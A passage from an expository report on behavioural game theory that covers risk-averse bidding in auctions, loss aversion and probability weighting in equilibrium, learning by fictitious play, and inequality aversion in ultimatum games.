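For example, suppose Ann values the object at $60, and Ben is equally likely to value it at any amount from $0 to $100 and will bid half his value. If Ann bids $30, she has a 60% chance of a $30 profit, for an expected profit of $18. If she bids $40, she has an 80% chance of a $20 profit, for an expected profit of $16. A risk-neutral Ann therefore bids $30. With square-root utility, the two bids give expected utilities of 3.29 and 3.58, so she bids $40. She accepts $10 less profit if she wins in return for a better chance of winning, much as she might pay a premium for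 insurance.

Now suppose n bidders each have utility u(x) = x^(1−r) and a value equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Everyone except Ann bids the same fraction k of their value.

1. Ann beats one rival with probability b/(100k), and beats all n − 1 of them with that probability raised to the power n − 1.
2. Her expected utility is therefore proportional to b^(n−1) × (v − b)^(1−r).
3. It is highest when a small increase in her bid raises the first factor by the same percentage as it lowers the second, which requires (n − 1)/b = (1 − r)/(v − b).
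4. Solving for b gives

b = v(n − 1)/(n − r).

The fraction k has dropped out, so if everyone has the same r, everyone bidding by this formula is an equilibrium.

| Bidders | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of value | 59% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 95% |

With two bidders, Ann maximises b × u(v − b), which has the same form as Nash's product for someone bargaining with a risk-neutral opponent. If she has square-root utility and values the object at $100, she bids $66.67 and keeps $33.33 if she wins, the same amount Ben got from the negotiation. In both cases, a risk-averse person accepts a smaller profit in exchange for a better chance of getting any.

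The formula needs adjusting when bidders have different attitudes to risk. In *First Price Auctions, Lotteries, And Risk Preferences Across Institutions*, Engel gives the example of a bidder with square-root utility and a value of 100 facing one risk-neutral rival. The formula gives a bid of 66.67, but the rival never bids more than 50, so the extra 16.67 does not raise the bidder's chance of winning. Researchers who estimate r from bids therefore often leave out bidders with very high values.

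### Why second-price auctions behave differently

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ann should bid her full value of $60, whatever her utility function, as long as she prefers more money to less.

Ann's bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays. If the highest rival bid is $45, any higher bid wins the object for $45, so bidding below her value of $60 can only make her miss a profitable purchase. If the highest rival bid is $70, she could win only by paying $10 more than the object is worth to her. She can check each case without comparing a gamble with a sure sum, so the curvature of her utility function does not affect her best bid.

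First-price and second-price auctions earn the same average revenue when bidders are risk-neutral. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $100. The higher value averages $66.67 and the lower averages $33.33. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lower value, which averages $33.33. In a first-price auction, risk-neutral bidders bid half their values, so the winner pays half the higher value, which also averages $33.33.

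If the bidders have square-root utility, the second-price auction still earns $33.33, but the first-price auction earns two-thirds of $66.67, or $44.44. With n bidders, the first-price auction earns n/(n − r) times as much as the second-price auction. The gap narrows as the number of bidders grows, falling to about 14% with four. A seller who assumed that bidders' utility was linear in money would expect both formats to earn the same revenue.

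*Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (Fu, Hartline and Hoy, 2018) credits several economists with proving in the early 1980s that first-price auctions raise more revenue than second-price auctions for very broad classes of risk-averse bidders. Steven Matthews showed in 1987 that bidders with exponential utility are indifferent between the two formats. They pay more on average in the first-price auction, but they know exactly what they will pay if they win.

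### Overbidding in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the formula by assigning each participant a value and paying the winner the difference between that value and the winning bid. In the 1980s James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker found that people usually overbid, meaning that they bid more than the risk-neutral equilibrium predicts, though normally still less than their value. Smith and Walker later found that bids rise with the stakes by more than a constant r would predict. This matches Holt and Laury's lotteries, in which people became more cautious over larger sums.

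Estimates of risk aversion based on bids are fairly similar across several studies. Engel reports estimates from his own auctions, from those of Cox, Smith and Walker, and from an experiment by Isaac and James. Goeree and colleagues estimate risk aversion from laboratory auctions while also allowing for noisy choices, as in a quantal response equilibrium. They compare their result with Campo, Perrigne and Vuong's estimate from timber auctions.

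| Data | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Cox, Smith and Walker's auctions | 0.65 |
| Isaac and James's auctions | 0.50 |
| Engel's auctions | 0.63 |
| Goeree and colleagues' auction estimate | 0.52 |
| Timber auctions | 0.56 |

With four bidders, an r of 0.65 means bidding about 90% of the object's value instead of 75%. The timber estimate is useful because it comes from businesses with real money at stake. But nobody outside a timber company knows what a stand of trees is worth to it, so researchers must infer both the values and r from the same bids.

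These values are higher than the roughly 0.3 implied by lottery choices at similar stakes, so something other than risk aversion could also be raising bids.

### The dispute over overbidding

In 1989 the economist Glenn Harrison objected that mistakes in these auctions cost participants very little, so their bids are weak evidence of their preferences. For example, an auction might have four bidders whose values range from $0 to $10. Ann's value is $8, and the other three are risk neutral and bid accordingly.

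| Ann's bid | Average earnings | r implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|
| $5.60 | $1.00 | −0.29 |
| $6.00 | $1.02 | 0 |
| $6.40 | $0.99 | 0.25 |
| $6.86 | $0.87 | 0.50 |

If Ann is risk neutral and carelessly bids $6.40, she loses only about three cents on average, but an analyst who trusts the formula will conclude that she is noticeably risk averse. Small losses alone don't explain overbidding, though, because Ann would lose about the same by bidding $5.60, so careless bidders should err in both directions. If they chose completely at random between zero and their value, they would bid half of it on average, well below the 75% that a risk-neutral bidder would bid. Noise can therefore make estimates of r unreliable, but something else must be raising the bids. Engel notes that when Goeree and colleagues compared several explanations of overbidding, risk aversion fitted best.

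A more serious challenge is that the same people can look cautious in one task and bold in another. Harrison tested this in 1990 by asking people to name the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery ticket. The experimenter then drew a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was at least that high. Sellers received the offer rather than the price they named, so their best strategy was to name the ticket's true certainty equivalent. Harrison's participants seemed much less risk averse than Cox, Smith and Walker's bidders.

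Isaac and James had the same participants bid in an auction and name selling prices, so that differences between people could not explain differences between the tasks. As a group, participants looked risk averse in the auction and more risk seeking when they named prices. Their ranking by risk aversion also changed, and the most cautious bidders were not the most cautious sellers. Goeree and colleagues note that the two measures may even be inversely related. If so, the risk-aversion parameter r estimated from an auction can't describe someone's utility of money in general.

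Engel repeated the comparison using Holt and Laury's menu instead of selling prices. Thirty-two students at Florida State University completed the menu and then bid in 30 auctions in groups of four. Their average r in the auctions was 0.63, and their average switching point on the menu implied an r between 0.41 and 0.68. Engel concludes that the bids reflect actual risk aversion.

His results for individuals are less convincing. Only seven of the 22 people he compared had an auction estimate within the range implied by their own lottery choices. One person was close to risk neutral on the menu but had an r of 0.94 in the auction, which means bidding about 98% of the object's value. The correlation between the two measures was 0.56, so they probably have something in common, but we could not predict someone's bids very accurately from their lottery choices.

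The selling-price method may be part of the problem, since it doesn't always make people appear risk-seeking. *An Experimental Test of Precautionary Bidding* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2010) used it with 75 students in Munich, who priced 11 even-chance gambles. The average price of each gamble was below its expected value.

Kocher and colleagues then had the students bid in groups of three, sometimes for a sure sum and sometimes for a gamble. For example, someone who had priced an even chance of €6.36 or €2.36 at €4.21 would bid for that gamble in one auction and for a sure €4.21 in another. The students bid less for the gambles, whereas the two bids would have been the same if certainty equivalents contained all the relevant information.

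Expected utility theory can explain the direction of this difference. Someone who wins a gamble might end up with the lower prize, and any cash they kept by bidding low would partly make up for this. If people mind a given risk less as they get richer, they will therefore bid less for the gamble than for its certainty equivalent. But when Kocher and colleagues used particular utility functions to predict the size of the bids, risk-averse equilibrium worked reasonably well for sure sums and failed for gambles.

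Regret could also raise bids. Someone who values an object at $60, bids $40 and learns that it sold for $45 may regret missing a profit. Bidders who expect to feel this regret will bid more to avoid it. Unlike ordinary risk aversion, this explanation implies that bids depend on what losers will find out. Emel Filiz-Ozbay and Erkut Ozbay reported in 2007 that people did bid more when they knew they would learn the winning bid if they lost. But in 2015 Peter Katuščák, Fabio Michelucci and Miroslav Zajíček found no effect of feedback in a larger experiment, so the evidence for regret is mixed.

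Loss aversion could also explain high bids. A bidder who expects to win may come to regard the object as theirs and then experience losing the auction as a loss. In a first-price auction with assigned values, this could produce much the same bids as a concave utility function. High bids alone therefore show that participants do not act like risk-neutral players in equilibrium, but not which assumption is wrong.

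### Bidders in systems designed for linear money

Economists and computer scientists often design auctions for quasi-linear bidders, whose utility is the value of what they get minus the price they pay. A mechanism, a set of rules that turns bids into allocations and payments, is truthful if these bidders do best by reporting their real values.

Risk-averse bidders still bid truthfully in a single second-price auction, but it isn't necessarily the best choice for the seller. Fu and colleagues consider bidders whose utility rises in proportion to profit up to a cap and then stays flat. Suppose the winner values the object at $100 and gets no benefit from profit above $30, while the other bidder values it at $20. In a second-price auction, the winner pays $20 and makes a profit of $80, of which $50 is worthless to them. Charging $70 would give the seller $50 more and leave the winner just as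 happy.

A first-price auction captures much of this money even if the seller doesn't know the cap, because nobody would bid more than $30 below their value. Fu and colleagues prove that with two or more similar bidders of this kind, and under standard assumptions about their values, a first-price auction earns at least a fifth of the greatest possible revenue. The second-price auction has no comparable guarantee.

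Bidding one's true value can stop being the best strategy when someone buys several things at once. Money becomes more valuable to the bidder as they spend it, perhaps because they have a budget or better uses for what remains. Suppose an advertiser enters 100 second-price auctions, each for a click worth $1, and the highest rival bids are spread evenly between $0 and $1. If money has a constant value, the advertiser should bid $1 every time and will win all 100 clicks for about $50.

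Now suppose the first dollar spent costs the advertiser $1 of value, but the cost of each further dollar rises steadily, reaching $2 once they have spent $12.50 and $5 once they have spent $50. Spending $50 would then cost them $150 of value for clicks worth $100. Their best bid is 50 cents, which wins about 50 clicks for $12.50. Another click would cost just over 50 cents, and since each dollar now costs $2 of value, it wouldn't be worth buying.

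*Non-quasi-linear Agents in Quasi-linear Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Cole and colleagues, 2020) proves that this response works in any mechanism that is truthful for quasi-linear bidders. A bidder who values money more as they spend it can do best by multiplying all their values by one factor, which is 1 divided by the value of the last dollar spent (here, ½). If the mechanism breaks ties suitably, there is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone bids this way.

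Babaioff and colleagues judge these equilibria by adding up how much money each bidder would be willing to pay for what they receive. They don't add up utilities, because a bidder who values an object at 1 and each dollar at 1 acts exactly like one who values the object at 100 and each dollar at 100. For divisible goods whose values add together, simultaneous second-price auctions always achieve at least half the maximum total willingness to pay in these equilibria, and in some cases no more than half.

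They prove a similar result for revenue. A seller could set a fixed price for each good and let buyers choose in turn. If the auctions use the best such prices as minimum bids, they are guaranteed to earn at least half as much revenue as selling at those prices would. Designing a market as if utility were linear in money can therefore lead to substantial losses, but these losses are bounded.

These guarantees apply only if bidders reach an equilibrium. In 2021 Xi Chen, Christian Kroer and Rachitesh Kumar studied second-price auctions in which bidders have fixed budgets and scale down their bids to stay within them. They proved that finding an equilibrium in these auctions is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, a problem that no known method always solves quickly. Earlier tests suggested that equilibria are not hard to find in practice, so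 the difficulty may arise only in unusual markets.

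## Equilibrium among loss-averse and other non-expected-utility players

So far in this report, we could correct a monetary payoff table by replacing each sum with its utility and then solving the game as usual. That works only if each sum has one fixed utility. For a loss-averse player, the value of $1 depends on whether it counts as a gain or a loss, which may depend on what the player expects from the game. If a player distorts probabilities, averaging the numbers in the cells gives the wrong answer whatever those numbers are.

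### A matching game with losses

Ann wants to match Ben's action, and Ben wants a mismatch. The first sum in each cell is Ann's.

| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Up** | $3, $0 | −$1, $1 |
| **Ann plays Down** | −$1, $1 | $1, $0 |

In equilibrium, Ann plays Up half the time, because that makes Ben indifferent. Ben's probability of playing Left, q, has to make Ann indifferent, so it depends on how she values money. Suppose a loss matters twice as much to her as a gain of the same size (λ = 2), and her value curve is otherwise straight.

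| How Ann values money | Value of Up | Value of Down | Ben plays Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its amount | 4q − 1 | 1 − 2q | 1/3 |
| λ = 2, reference point $0 | 5q − 2 | 1 − 3q | 3/8 |
| λ = 2, reference point $1 | 6q − 4 | −4q | 2/5 |

For example, a player whose reference point is $1 values $3 at 2, $1 at 0, and −$1 at −4, because the loss of $2 counts double.

When Ben plays Left a third of the time, Up loses money twice as often as Down. Loss aversion therefore makes Up less attractive, and Ben has to play Left more often to keep Ann indifferent. Her average earnings happen to equal q dollars, so they rise from 33 cents to 40 cents, much as risk aversion raised earnings in Ochs's game.

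The prediction changes by less than seven percentage points, but an analyst can still choose the prediction by choosing the reference point. *On Loss Aversion in Bimatrix Games* argues that reference points should not be fixed in advance, and that how players see an outcome should depend on their own strategies, their payoffs and what their opponents do.

### Making the reference point part of the equilibrium

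*Loss aversion equilibrium* (Shalev, 2000) requires players' reference points to match what they expect from the game. With a reference point of r, a sum x is worth x to the player if it is at least r, and x − (λ − 1)(r − x) if it is lower. The reference point is consistent if the gamble's value, calculated this way, is also r. With λ = 2, an even chance of $100 or nothing has a consistent reference point of $33.33, because ½ × 100 + ½ × (0 − 33.33) = 33.33.

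In Ann's game, λ = 2 gives two conditions:

1. Up and Down must be equally good for her, which requires q = (3 + r)/(8 + 2r).
2. Their common value must equal the reference point, so 1 − q(3 + r) = r.

The solution is r ≈ −$0.085 and q ≈ 37.2%. Ann's expected payoff is slightly below $0, so q is close to the 37.5% predicted for a reference point of $0.

The two approaches differ more when loss aversion is extreme. If we fix the reference point at $0 and keep raising λ, Ben's probability of playing Left approaches 50%. In Shalev's equilibrium it never exceeds about 41%, because a very loss-averse Ann comes to expect a poor result, which lowers her reference point.

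In the working-paper version, Shalev (1997) proves that every simultaneous-move game has such an equilibrium. Pure-strategy Nash equilibria also remain equilibria under loss aversion if the game has no chance moves. A player who is sure of getting $3 expects $3, so any switch that would pay less money would also count as a loss.

Loss aversion can still add equilibria in which a player avoids risk. In one example, a player can bet on either of two results, winning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or take a sure 0.4. A player without loss aversion would bet, since tossing a coin between the two bets pays 0.5 on average. With λ = 2, the coin toss is worth only about 0.33, so the player takes the 0.4.

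Games with several stages can be harder to solve. Shalev describes someone with λ = 2 who can take a job worth 8 or go to business school. Half of students fail and get 0. A graduate can take a Wall Street job worth 21 or attempt a PhD, which is equally likely to yield 40 or 10.

| Plan | Value at the start | Value after graduating |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first job | 8 | – |
| Business school, then Wall Street | 7 | 21 |
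| Business school, then PhD | 8⅓ | 20 |

At the start, the best plan is business school and then the PhD. Because failing is still possible, expectations are low enough that even the 10 counts as a gain. After graduating, 10 would be a disappointment, so the person prefers Wall Street. But at the start, business school followed by Wall Street is worth less than the first job. If the reference point adjusts along the way, no plan stays best throughout. Someone who foresees the change of mind will take the first job.

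Shalev suggested that future experiments test the theory by measuring people's loss aversion, letting them learn about each other's, and having them play games in which loss aversion changes the equilibrium.

### Weighting probabilities

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. If Ann has λ = 2 and a reference point of $0, and applies Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curves to the probabilities of Ben's actions, Ben plays Left about 32% of the time. Loss aversion alone had raised this figure from 33% to 37.5%, but the weighting more than cancels that increase. A model that adds only loss aversion is therefore further from the 32% prediction than one that uses money alone.

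This calculation assumes that Ann distorts only the uncertainty about Ben. If she also distorts the probabilities of her own coin tosses, she may refuse to randomise.

In Ochs's game with X = 4, Ann wins $4 at Up/Left, $1 at Down/Right and nothing otherwise. If she values money linearly but treats a probability p of winning at least some amount as p², she is indifferent between Up and Down when Ben plays Left a third of the time. Up then gives her a one-third chance of $4, worth 4 × (1/3)² = 0.44, and Down gives her a two-thirds chance of $1, worth (2/3)² = 0.44.

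Now suppose Ann tosses a coin to choose between the two actions. Her chance of winning at least $1 is a half, and her chance of winning a further $3 is a sixth. The toss is worth 1 × (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 0.33, less than either action. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent between the toss and either action, because the average of two equal utilities is the same number. Ann prefers either action to the toss because her valuation is not linear in probabilities.

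This game has no equilibrium unless both players randomise. Ann won't, so it has no Nash equilibrium.

Other weighting curves have the opposite effect. With linear value and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve for gains, Ann is indifferent between Up and Down when each is worth 0.72, but the coin toss is worth 0.80, so she strictly prefers to randomise. After the coin lands, however, she would rather toss it again, so she has to commit to the result.

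People seem to differ in whether they like or dislike mixtures of lotteries. Crawford's *Equilibrium without Independence* (1990) describes an experiment by Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang in which people ranked two lotteries and a random mixture of them. Expected utility theory requires the mixture to rank between the two, but 45% of the observations violated this. Of those violations, 59% were consistent with liking mixtures and 41% with disliking them. Three later studies also found violations in both directions, in roughly equal numbers.

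### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford restores equilibrium with an equilibrium in beliefs, in which the probabilities are each player's beliefs about what the other will do, so players do not have to randomize. Each player may believe that the other will choose any action that is a best reply, and the players' beliefs must be consistent with each other.

In the example above, Ann believes that Ben plays Left with probability 1/3, and Ben believes that Ann plays Up with probability 1/2. Ann is indifferent between Up and Down, so she can pick either. Ben doesn't know which she has picked, and this uncertainty makes him indifferent between his own options too.

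Crawford proves that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game with complete information if players' preferences are continuous, so that small changes in probability never cause a jump in value. The proof replaces each player who dislikes mixtures with an imaginary one who doesn't mind them. The new game has a Nash equilibrium, and the probabilities in that equilibrium serve as beliefs in the original game. If no player dislikes mixtures, as under expected utility, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same.

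This also answers the common objection that businesses don't make decisions by tossing coins. But the prediction is weaker, because the theory doesn't determine which of her best replies Ann will choose. If both players dislike mixtures, raising Ann's prize changes only what she must believe about Ben. The theory therefore can't explain why people in her role play Up more often when it pays more, a problem it shares with ordinary mixed equilibrium.

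### Players who hedge against their opponents

A preference for mixing could explain that behaviour. In *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility* (Beggs 2021), players are more cautious about uncertainty that comes from other people than about their own randomising. If Ann plays Up with probability p in Ochs's game with X = 4, her expected payoff is 4p if Ben plays Left and 1 − p if he plays Right. She applies a concave function to each of these expected payoffs and weights the results by Ben's probabilities.

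Always playing Up would leave her with nothing if Ben played Right, so she mixes to protect herself. Unlike an ordinary mixed strategy, mixing for protection doesn't require the two actions to be equally good, so a larger prize for Up can make her play it more often.

With a square-root function for both players, the formulas in Beggs predict that Ann plays Up 57% of the time and Ben plays Right 64% of the time. These predictions are close to the 56% and 65% observed in Ochs's experiment. Ordinary square-root utility could explain only Ben's frequency. When X is 9, the hedging model predicts a higher frequency of Up for Ann, 61%.

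Beggs compared the model with data from several experiments. In variants of matching pennies, it performed well compared with quantal response equilibrium, even when quantal response equilibrium allowed for risk aversion. It fitted less well in a set of games by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, in which risk from the opponent matters little.

The model could also explain why Ochs's participants seemed risk averse even though he paid them in lottery tickets. Someone can be risk neutral about a draw with known odds but cautious about what another player will do.

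The hedging is easier to understand over many rounds than in one. If Ann plays once and her coin flip leads her to play Up, she still gets nothing when Ben plays Right. In the model, she must value the average of her possible payoffs even though she will receive only one of them.

### Dominated actions and prospect theory

Metzger and Rieger (2019), in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, find that in games, players who follow the original version of prospect theory are better at avoiding dominated actions than players who follow the 1992 version.

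The original theory gives each probability its own weight. When Ann compares two actions in a game, the probabilities of Left and Right are the same for both, so each column gets the same weight. If one action pays less in every column, its weighted total must be lower. The original theory overvalued the gamble with ten prizes just under $100 because the gamble had ten small probabilities and the alternative was a single certainty. That mismatch can't occur when both actions have the same columns.

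In the 1992 version of prospect theory, a result's weight depends on how it ranks among an action's other results and on whether it is a gain or a loss. The same column can therefore have different weights under two actions. The working-paper version, Metzger and Rieger (2018), gives an example in which the player's reference point is 7 and the opponent is equally likely to play either column.

| | Left | Right |
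|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5 | 5 |
| **Bottom** | 6 | 7 |

Both of Top's outcomes are losses, so their weights add up to 1 and Top is worth 5. Bottom has a loss and a gain, each with a weight of about 0.35, so it is worth 0.35 × 6 + 0.35 × 7 ≈ 4.6. The player chooses Top, although Bottom pays more in both columns.

However, the example gives the reference amount a value of 7, whereas in prospect theory it has a value of zero. If we measure values from the reference point, Top is worth −2 and Bottom about −0.35, so the player chooses Bottom. The same correction works in any game, because when the reference amount is worth zero, a player who follows the 1992 theory always prefers an action that pays more in every column. The example is therefore not a good reason to avoid the theory.

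Their example with a mixed strategy doesn't depend on that assumption. The player can choose an action that pays 3 or 0, one that pays 0 or 3, or a sure 1. Tossing a coin between the first two averages 1.5 in either column, so it dominates the sure 1 if value is linear. But if the opponent is equally likely to play either column, the toss is worth only three times the weight the player gives a 50% chance. A player whose weight is below a third prefers the sure 1. Tversky and Kahneman estimate the weight at 0.42, which makes the toss worth 1.26, so the typical player in their experiment would not choose the dominated action.

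Metzger and Rieger also prove that games always have an equilibrium under both versions of prospect theory when reference points are fixed. Their players distort only the opponent's probabilities, so they are willing to randomize between equally good actions. Rindone, Greco and Di Gaetano take a different approach in *On prospects and games*, which covers games with two players and two strategies each. They find that dominant strategies remain dominant, but that a game without one may have no equilibrium. An analyst who applies prospect theory to a game therefore has to decide which probabilities players distort, and experiments with individual gambles don't settle this.

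### Playing several games at once

With so many possible theories, we could start instead from conditions that any reasonable one should meet. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, consider three:

- **Bracketing:** someone who plays two unrelated games at once, and earns the sum of their payoffs, may treat each separately. If the theory allows one pattern of play in the first game and another in the second, it must allow players to follow both independently.
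- **Monotonicity:** players never choose an action more often than one with a higher expected payoff.
- **Anonymity:** the same rule applies to every player.

Any theory that meets all three conditions can predict only Nash equilibria, or only logit quantal response equilibria with a single noise level. It may predict just some of these equilibria.

The proof depends on whether players ever make obvious mistakes. Suppose they never choose $0 when they could have $1, but in some game they sometimes choose an action that pays 10 cents less on average than another.

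1. Let them play 11 copies of that game, along with the choice between $1 and $0.
2. Choosing the better action in all 11 copies and taking the $0 pays 10 cents more on average than choosing the worse action in all 11 and taking the $1.
3. If they treat the games separately, they sometimes do the second but never the first, because they never take the $0.
4. This violates monotonicity, so they can never choose the worse action, and they must be playing a Nash equilibrium.

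If players sometimes choose $0 over $1, bracketing leads to the logit formula. Suppose they choose $1 over $0 with odds of 3 to 1. Over two such choices, they take both dollars rather than neither with odds of 9 to 1. Each extra dollar of difference in payoffs triples the odds, so the odds are an exponential function of that difference.

The logit formula therefore has a justification beyond convenience. The conditions also leave only one noise parameter, which addresses Haile and colleagues' objection that quantal response equilibrium is too flexible.

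People don't always satisfy the conditions, though. In Goeree and colleagues' Game 4, players in Ben's role chose the safe action, Left, 65% of the time. Given how their opponents played, Left would have paid them about 181 cents on average and the risky action, Right, about 201, so their choices violate monotonicity in expected money.

Sandomirskiy and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker condition that doesn't assume risk neutrality. Players must not favour an action over one that is at least as likely to pay more than any given amount. Together with bracketing and anonymity, this still implies that each player reduces an action's possible payoffs to a single number, and either chooses the action with the highest number or responds to the numbers through the logit formula. The number must be a weighted average of certainty equivalents of the form

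(1/a) × ln(average of e^(aX)),

where X is the payoff. Negative values of a represent caution and positive values boldness. As a approaches zero, the formula gives the expected value.

The table shows a player who gives equal weight to a = −0.02 and a = 0.02, with payoffs in dollars.

| Chance of $100 | Cautious value | Bold value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.52 | $24.70 | $14.61 |
| 50% | $28.31 | $71.69 | $50.00 |
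| 90% | $75.30 | $95.48 | $85.39 |

This player pays more than the expected value for a long shot and less for a likely win, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. But adding $10 to every payoff always adds $10 to the gamble's value. In expected utility theory, only linear and exponential utility functions have this property, and neither can make a player overpay for long shots and underpay for likely wins. So no transformation of the payoff table can turn this player into an expected-utility maximiser.

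The family includes Nash equilibrium with exponential utility when players always choose the best action. When players choose with noise, only the risk-neutral case matches a logit equilibrium with transformed payoffs. Goeree and colleagues' model, which transforms the payoffs before adding noise, therefore violates bracketing.

Sandomirskiy and colleagues also derive a simpler version for experiments, in which noisy players respond to a weighted combination of an action's worst, average and best payoffs. This version has only three parameters, and its players can be cautious in one game and bold in another.

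Bracketing has some experimental support. Sandomirskiy and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by James Bland in which most participants treated the parts of a combined game separately, even when this cost them money. This tendency is stronger than the theory requires, which is only that separate play be possible when the games are unrelated.

### Learning from past play

An equilibrium is more useful as a prediction if players can reach it without calculating it. In fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning, each player assumes that the opponent will choose each action with the same frequency as in the past, and picks the best reply.

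Suppose Ann and Ben repeatedly play the matching game with losses, and Ann has λ = 2 and a reference point of $0. If Ben has played Left in 30% of past rounds, Ann plays Down, because she is indifferent only when Left's share is 37.5%. Once Ben has seen Down more than half the time, he plays Left, which raises Left's share. When that share passes 37.5%, Ann switches to Up, and Ben eventually responds with Right. Each new round changes the overall frequencies by less than the one before, so the swings shrink and the frequencies approach the equilibrium.

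Mathematicians have proved that these frequencies converge for expected-utility maximisers in two-by-two games, and in almost all games where one player has two actions and the other has more. The frequencies can cycle forever if both players have three actions. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) studies players who evaluate gambles in other ways, such as with prospect theory or measures of financial risk.

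Liang and colleagues prove that, in two-by-two games, fictitious play converges much as it does for expected-utility maximisers if each player's preference changes once as one of the opponent's actions becomes more likely. Ann's preference meets this condition because she prefers Down when the probability of Left is below 37.5% and Up when it is above.

Some valuations make a player's preferences change more than once as the probabilities vary. For example, a player who subtracts a penalty for variance from the average payoff may prefer a gamble when either result is nearly certain, but prefer a sure sum when the result is uncertain. Fictitious play still converges to an equilibrium in two-by-two games if the number of changes is finite and ties are broken by suitable rules.

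The guarantee fails when one player has a third action. Liang and colleagues construct a game in which the player with two actions judges each action by the average of its worst outcomes, and the player with three actions is risk neutral. In a version of fictitious play where beliefs change continuously, play may never converge. An expected-utility maximiser in the same role would normally learn to play an equilibrium, so in this game one player's attitude to risk determines whether equilibrium is a reasonable prediction.

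They also identify a class of larger games in which convergence is still certain. In these games, the first player's best reply depends only on one weighted average of the opponent's probabilities, and preferences again change a finite number of times.

These are mathematical results about players who remember every round, weigh all rounds equally and never make mistakes. Experiments would have to show whether people with these attitudes to risk learn in the same way.

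## Games in which players care about each other's money

Curved utility, loss aversion and distorted probabilities affect how players value their own money, but players may also care how much the other player gets. Sarah in *Golden Balls* might prefer sharing the jackpot to taking all of it, and the students at Tsinghua played as if they wanted their opponents to earn less. A monetary payoff table lists both players' sums, but an analyst who treats each player's own sum as that player's payoff assumes that players don't care about the other sum.

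### A utility function with two incomes

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that some people care only about their own money and others also dislike inequality. If Ann gets x and Ben gets y, her utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

Each dollar by which Ann is behind Ben subtracts α from her utility, and each dollar by which she is ahead subtracts β. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead (α ≥ β). In effect, people are loss averse, with an equal split as the reference point.

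At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because giving it away costs $1 but narrows the gap by $2. At β = 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce their lead. Fehr and Schmidt find that implausible, so they keep β below 1. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would pay $1 to reduce the payoff of someone ahead of them by $1.25.

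Suppose Ann and Ben divide $100, and Ann has α = 1 and β = 0.6.

| Ann's share | Ben's share | Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | −100 |
| $20 | $80 | −40 |
| $33.33 | $66.67 | 0 |
| $50 | $50 | 50 |
| $80 | $20 | 44 |
| $100 | $0 | 40 |

Ann's utility falls once her share passes one half, because each further dollar adds 1 but also widens her lead by $2, which subtracts 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The same happens for anyone with β above 0.5. Her utility of money is therefore non-monotonic when she divides a fixed sum. If Ben's share stayed fixed at $20, she would want as much as she could get, since each extra dollar would add 1 and subtract only 0.6. As with the one-cent tip, the non-monotonicity is no longer a problem once we describe the whole outcome, which here includes Ben's share as well as hers.

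### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum that way; if not, neither gets anything. Unlike the bargainers in Nash's theory, the responder can't ask for different terms. If both players care only about their own money, the responder accepts any positive offer, so the proposer offers the smallest positive amount possible.

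A responder who dislikes inequality may prefer to reject a low offer, because rejection leaves both players with nothing and has a utility of 0. Accepting a share s below one half is worth s − α(1 − 2s), which is negative when

s < α/(1 + 2α).

This threshold stays below one half no matter how large α is. The table shows the values of α that Fehr and Schmidt chose to match the results of ultimatum experiments.

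| α | Proportion of people | Lowest share they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Any |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

A proposer who cares only about money should offer these responders a third. Nine in ten will accept, so the proposer keeps 60% of the sum on average, compared with 45% from offering a quarter and 30% from offering almost nothing. An offer of 44% is certain to be accepted but leaves the proposer only 56%. A risk-averse proposer will still choose it if r is above about 0.42. A fair offer is therefore weak evidence that the proposer cares about fairness.

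In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review, roughly 60–80% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and only 3% were below 20%. A 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered 40% on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected low offers much more often, but most proposers avoided making them.

The dictator game removes the fear of rejection, because the recipient has to accept whatever the proposer gives. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) cites a meta-analysis in which dictators gave away 28% of the money on average and 36% of them gave nothing. Proposers in the ultimatum game therefore seem to make offers partly out of generosity and partly out of fear of rejection. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that dictators will give half if β is above 0.5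 and nothing if it is below. Explaining gifts in between requires a dislike of being ahead that grows faster as the lead grows, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that some people's preferences are nonlinear in this way.

### Ultimatum games with high stakes

A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 to punish an unfair proposer gives up much less than one who rejects $2,000 out of $10,000. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, however, the stakes don't affect the smallest share a responder will accept. Multiplying both players' sums by 1,000 multiplies every utility by 1,000, so a responder with α = 1 still demands at least a third of the total. Replacing each sum x with x^(1−r) doesn't make the smallest acceptable share depend on the stakes, because raising the stakes still multiplies every utility by the same factor.

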